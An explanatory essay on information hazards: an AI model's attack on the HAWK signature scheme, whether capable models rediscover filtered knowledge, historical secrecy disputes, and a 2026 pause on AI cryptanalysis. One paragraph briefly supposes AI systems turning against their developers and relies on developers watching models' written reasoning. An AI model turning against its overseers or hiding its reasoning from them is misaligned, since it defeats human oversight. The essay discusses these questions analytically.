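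The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ units to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed any version of HAWK, so the attack put no one in danger. If HAWK had been in use, the attack would have been hazardous knowledge.

No one knew of the attack before the model found it, so a developer could not have filtered out documents that described it. Removing all cryptography from the training data might have prevented the discovery, but it would also have prevented the model from finding such a flaw before anyone relied on the scheme, which is the purpose of the review.

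Mythos Preview had help finding the attack. It first read widely in the published research, and it got occasional guidance from the researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. One success is also little evidence of how often such searches fail. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks, is a broader test. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models broke 65% to 86% of the schemes in its easier tier and six to twelve full-strength schemes in the harder one. The models may have used published attacks to break some of these schemes, so HAWK is the clearer case of discovery.

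How hard the results were to check mattered here too. The HAWK attack can run from start to finish on a computer, so the model could test its own work. The same model needed about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That attack needs far too much computation to run, and two of Anthropic's researchers spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct, which shows that even in mathematics a model can produce ideas faster than people can verify them.

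Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing it, though whether laboratories should publish such findings is itself in dispute.

### Can a capable model stay ignorant?

Some readers of *Deep Ignorance* objected that filtering can work only on models that aren't very clever. One thought that a truly general intelligence that knew chemistry and biology well would easily work out whatever its developer had left out. Another argued that a model would reconstruct missing knowledge with the same abilities that make it useful, so a developer could prevent this only by severely weakening those abilities. That reader conceded that language models had so far been bad at innovation. That was fair in 2025 but no longer is, after HAWK and results such as Claude Fable 5's resolution of the Jacobian Conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

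Roger, who helped design the retraining test for unlearning, had already argued the other side. Roger thinks some information is very hard to rediscover from scratch, even for a model that is good at reasoning silently. A model could work out other information with enough time, but current models would have to do much of that thinking in writing, where a developer could notice it. Roger expects models to become able to work out more, and doesn't think removal would restrain a superintelligence. The argument was mainly about AI systems that might turn against their developers. It applies less well to people misusing open-weight models, because nobody is watching what a model writes on a private machine.

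Both sides are right about some kinds of knowledge. HAWK supports the critics where a model can derive the answer and check it quickly. Roger's argument is stronger for arbitrary facts that take weeks to test, because no amount of intelligence can derive them from general knowledge. It is unclear how much of the hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry is arbitrary in this sense, and how many hints the harmless literature contains. Neither argument matters if the model can look the answer up.

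An experiment proposed in *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) could narrow the disagreement. The experimenter would remove a known result from a model, together with its *forget-closure*, meaning every paraphrase, intermediate step and chain of facts that leads to it. After checking that the removal had worked, the experimenter would give the model only basic principles and tools and see whether it could derive the result again. Yang suggested starting with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

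One of Yang's examples was the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to search for a phrase in a text. Zhao and colleagues included it among the 20 algorithms they tested, and none of their models recovered it without a hint. But they made the models unlearn answers to questions about each algorithm, which is much less than its whole forget-closure. Unlearning also makes the results hard to interpret, because a model that recovers an algorithm may be drawing on leftover memory, while one that fails may have been damaged by the unlearning.

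Researchers could get a cleaner answer by training models of increasing ability from scratch, with a harmless subject filtered out of the training data. They could then record how many hints and checks each model needed to catch up with an otherwise identical unfiltered model. If the critics are right, those numbers should keep falling as ability increases, until the gap in the training data hardly matters, but if Roger is right, they should level off for some facts however capable the model becomes.

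The test would have to include physical experiments to be very informative about biology or chemistry. For example, a model that had never read about glazes could ask for kiln firings, and the researchers could count how many more it needed than its twin. Nobody appears to have run such a comparison.

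## Can dangerous information be kept from spreading at all?

A search tool or a pasted document can give a model much of the information its developer withheld. To prevent that, someone would have to keep the information out of circulation. Governments and scientific journals have tried to do this since the 1940s, with mixed results that depend partly on the kind of information.

### A few bits can be enough

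Bostrom distinguishes information hazards partly by how they spread. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous without any details. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to ideas or data that are already known. A *signalling hazard* arises when people's actions indirectly reveal something about them that they meant to hide.

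A blueprint can run to millions of bits, but an idea hazard may be only the news that something is possible. If a potter thinks a lost glaze has a 1 in 16 chance of working in an electric kiln, learning that somebody has made it work provides 4 bits of information (−log₂(1/16)). The potter still has no recipe, but may now spend years looking for one. An attention hazard can be about as short, since identifying the one useful paper among 1,024 takes only 10 bits.

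Such short messages help experts most, since a beginner who hears that the glaze is possible is hardly any closer to making it.

Both kinds of leak have occurred with real weapons. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that such weapons were easy to make. A reporter later found the memo on a computer from Kabul. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed correctly that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies were sending similar warnings, so the letter may not have changed much.

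### The hydrogen bomb in a magazine

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as it existed, even if a private citizen worked it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act also ended most wartime sharing with Britain, which built its own bomb anyway and regained full cooperation only in 1958.

The main court test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had little scientific training and had pieced the account together from unclassified documents and interviews, to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about the weapons. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it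 could contribute to nuclear war.

The order lasted about six months. In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter on the same subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied weapons as a hobby. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional.

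By going to court, the government delayed the article by six months, but it also confirmed that an amateur's reconstruction was close enough to the truth to be worth suppressing, which readers could not otherwise have known. The case drew far more attention to the article than a small magazine could have, and led other people to look for the same material. One of them found a weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, available there since officials had declassified it by mistake.

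No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. That is weak evidence about whether the secrecy was worthwhile, since a hydrogen bomb also needs a working fission bomb, scarce materials and a large industry. The Nth Country Experiment had already suggested that secrecy would not stop capable physicists from producing a design on paper. Controls on uranium and plutonium have probably done more than secrecy to keep small groups from building nuclear weapons. Much dangerous biology and nearly all hacking don't require any ingredient that scarce.

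### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use in place of people to study flu. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

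That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods, which would go separately to health officials and vaccine researchers who needed them. The compromise was sensible in principle, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for sending them the details, and export and freedom-of-information laws made it hard to set one up.

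Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, supporting publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Restriction therefore delayed publication of the details by about half a year. It never contained the main result, because Fouchier had described the work at a conference in September 2011, before the board gave its advice. By then only the data hazard remained to be controlled, and copies of the manuscripts had already reached reviewers and colleagues.

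The dispute also led flu researchers to suspend this kind of experiment. They planned a pause of 60 days, but it lasted about a year. Opponents of the work welcomed the delay, while supporters thought it set back pandemic preparation. A more lasting result was a US policy, issued in March 2012, that required federal agencies to review risky research they were funding instead of waiting for a manuscript.

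### Horsepox

The third case involved almost no restriction. A Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. A drug company paid for the work, which was meant to lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but it is related to smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories. Critics feared that a published method would help someone recreate smallpox.

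Evans told a World Health Organization committee about the result in 2016, and the press reported it in 2017. Two journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its committee on dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Evans argued that the world had to accept that such synthesis was possible and plan for it.

The rejections delayed the paper but didn't conceal the achievement, which had been public for months. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who wrote about the episode later in 2018, pointed out that the coverage had added to the hazard. Reporters and critics explained what the method might mean for smallpox, which spread the idea far beyond the specialists who would have read the paper. People who object to a publication always face this difficulty, because a public objection draws attention to the danger and a private one may have no effect.

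### Deciding before the experiment

In all three cases the authorities acted late. Gregory Lewis and colleagues argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019) that biosecurity rules deal mostly with dangerous materials and are badly suited to information. They recommend judging the hazard before the work begins, asking how much the result would help defenders as well as attackers, and releasing it in whatever way gives attackers the smallest advantage. Esvelt similarly proposed that scientists in a few risky fields register their experiments in advance and ask peers for advice. He also wanted better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, a physical control that would still work after a paper was published.

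Early review matters because a single laboratory can undo everyone else's restraint. If 20 laboratories discover the same dangerous fact, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 64%

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. One solution is for the laboratories to confer and follow the majority, which under the same assumptions would make publication by mistake extremely unlikely. But they would first have to know about one another, and in a competitive field they may not.

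In 2026, a group of researchers applied the same thinking to the data used to train biological AI models. They proposed *biosecurity data levels*, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would stay open, but access would become stricter for the small portion most likely to give a model dangerous abilities, such as new measurements that link a virus's genes to how it spreads or causes disease.

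In the protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, the filtered models caught up with little effort because the missing sequences were in public databases. Restricting new data could keep future sequences out of reach, but nobody can recall the ones that are already public. Graded access would also need the kind of vetting system that was missing in 2012, and it would burden researchers at small institutions or in poor countries, who would have the most trouble proving that they qualify.

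### How long a secret lasts

Restraint achieves less when many laboratories could discover the same fact independently. If each of 20 laboratories has a 5% chance per year of discovering it, there is a 64% chance that at least one finds it within a year. On average, the first discovery takes about a year and a half, compared with about 20 years for a single laboratory. So a secret in a crowded field may last only a year or two, and AI agents that can run many searches at once should shorten that time.

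A short delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it. When a company has a fix for a flaw in its product, it can wait until customers have installed the fix before revealing the flaw. In biology, defenders may need years to develop and distribute a vaccine, and they may need the hazardous details to do it, in which case withholding those details slows defenders as well as attackers.

Advocates of openness also argue that errors in secret knowledge tend to go unnoticed. Outside scientists can't correct a classified result or build on it. Cryptographers take this especially seriously, because they trust a code only after many people have tried and failed to break it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in July 2026 that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world is choosing replacements for its old codes, so public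 attacks could eliminate weak candidates before they are adopted. Green's optimism depends on AI not breaking all the hard problems that cryptography relies on.

### The cryptography pause of 2026

Within months, a dispute over that kind of research tested the arguments on both sides. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

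On 2 December, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) gave the first official confirmation of any discovery. In a joint statement, they announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and judged that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA, which both breaks and protects codes, urged a faster move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

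The next day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their research at the NSA's request. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, adds that Google had stopped most of its work in November and that Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei is less certain that every company complied.

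Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December, which did not mention a pause. Their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but these don't affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

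Withholding the dates makes sense if the companies are worried about small leaks, because the time a discovery took is a clue to how hard it is to repeat. But the announcements had already revealed that weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. That knowledge is an idea hazard, and the authorities could hardly avoid spreading it, since people won't replace working systems without a reason. The warning had large effects even without technical details. Reuters reports that the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and that Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves to newer encryption.

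In this case, though, defenders can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, whereas an attacker needs the method. That makes the case for secrecy stronger than it was for the flu papers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. A secret that lasts until then would protect them, but organisations that move more slowly would need it to last longer. Switching can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

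Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, accepts secrecy of this limited kind. She welcomes coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure when defenders need time, but she opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that no one can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a slowdown would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

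Anthropic and OpenAI cite this argument approvingly in their statement, which suggests some unease about the government's approach. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which also supports Goldwasser, although they haven't revealed whether the weaknesses were the same. Pausing research also stops companies from finding flaws like HAWK's in the codes everyone is about to adopt.

The best argument for a pause is that thieves can't steal a discovery that nobody has made. The strength of that argument depends on how well the companies protect their findings and how soon others would make the same ones, and outsiders have little evidence about either. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to cryptography, the pause would have used up about two-thirds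 of the lead. But such estimates usually describe general ability, and a model that is 90 days behind might take longer than that to repeat a particular discovery.

The NSA may also want more than a pause. Reuters' sources describe proposals to require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do and let the agency see important findings first. It was unclear whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them. Seeing findings first would help the government warn people, but it would also let the NSA, which breaks codes, use a weakness before anyone fixed it. Clearances could shut out the many foreign experts at American companies, and some cryptographers outside the United States feared losing access to their own work.

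Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to claim the power to decide who sees such work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The last comparable attempt supports his view. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs, and eventually gave up. But those programs were already in wide use. A method known to a few dozen people should be easier to contain for a year than software anyone could copy.

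### A censor's toolkit

Even if withholding works, people may use it on information that shouldn't be withheld. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to keep models safe are dual-use. A filter that removes hazardous biology can remove historical accounts of a massacre in the same way. They want research on these methods to continue, but they want researchers to plan for deliberate misuse by governments and AI companies.

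Much of the evidence comes from China, where rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Chinese companies filter training data for forbidden keywords. The country's internet regulator reportedly also makes them prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Some Western models also avoid sensitive subjects when people write to them in simplified Chinese, probably because so much of the Chinese text they learned from had already been censored.

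These examples show that a government can censor models with fairly crude tools, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that it can also ban foreign models. Better methods of withholding could still make censorship harder to escape. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model to answer questions it had avoided because of Chinese censorship. If developers learn to build models that can't relearn a subject, a censor could use the same technique to prevent such retraining. Separate modules would also make censorship easier, since a company could delete whichever ones each government wanted removed.

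Filtering works poorly on widely repeated facts, which makes it less useful to censors. A filter would struggle to remove references to a famous protest from a worldwide collection of text, but it would do much better on text in a language where the state already controls most of what people publish.

One reply to the objection is that developers can limit the danger by withholding only a few narrow categories and publishing the list. Outsiders could then test whether a model lacks anything else. Independent audits and standard tests for suppressed information would help, and Ball and Hackemann call for both, along with enough competing models that users can switch. Such checks are difficult now because most companies disclose little about their filters.

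Publishing the rules isn't much of a safeguard unless they are narrow. China's rules are public, but they forbid content that harms "the nation's image", which can mean almost anything. The American rule on nuclear information was also public, and it was broad enough to cover a journalist's guesses. A category such as "methods for making these listed viruses more transmissible" is much harder to apply to political speech. A government can still add categories later, so the safeguard also depends on courts, journalists and rival developers who can object when it does.

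Removing only a narrow set of material also conflicts to some extent with publishing what was removed. An exact list of what a developer has removed would be an attention hazard, because readers could use it to identify the few documents in a large public literature that were worth finding. The developer could instead publish the general categories and show the exact list only to independent auditors. The public would then have to trust the auditors, but would need to trust the developer less.
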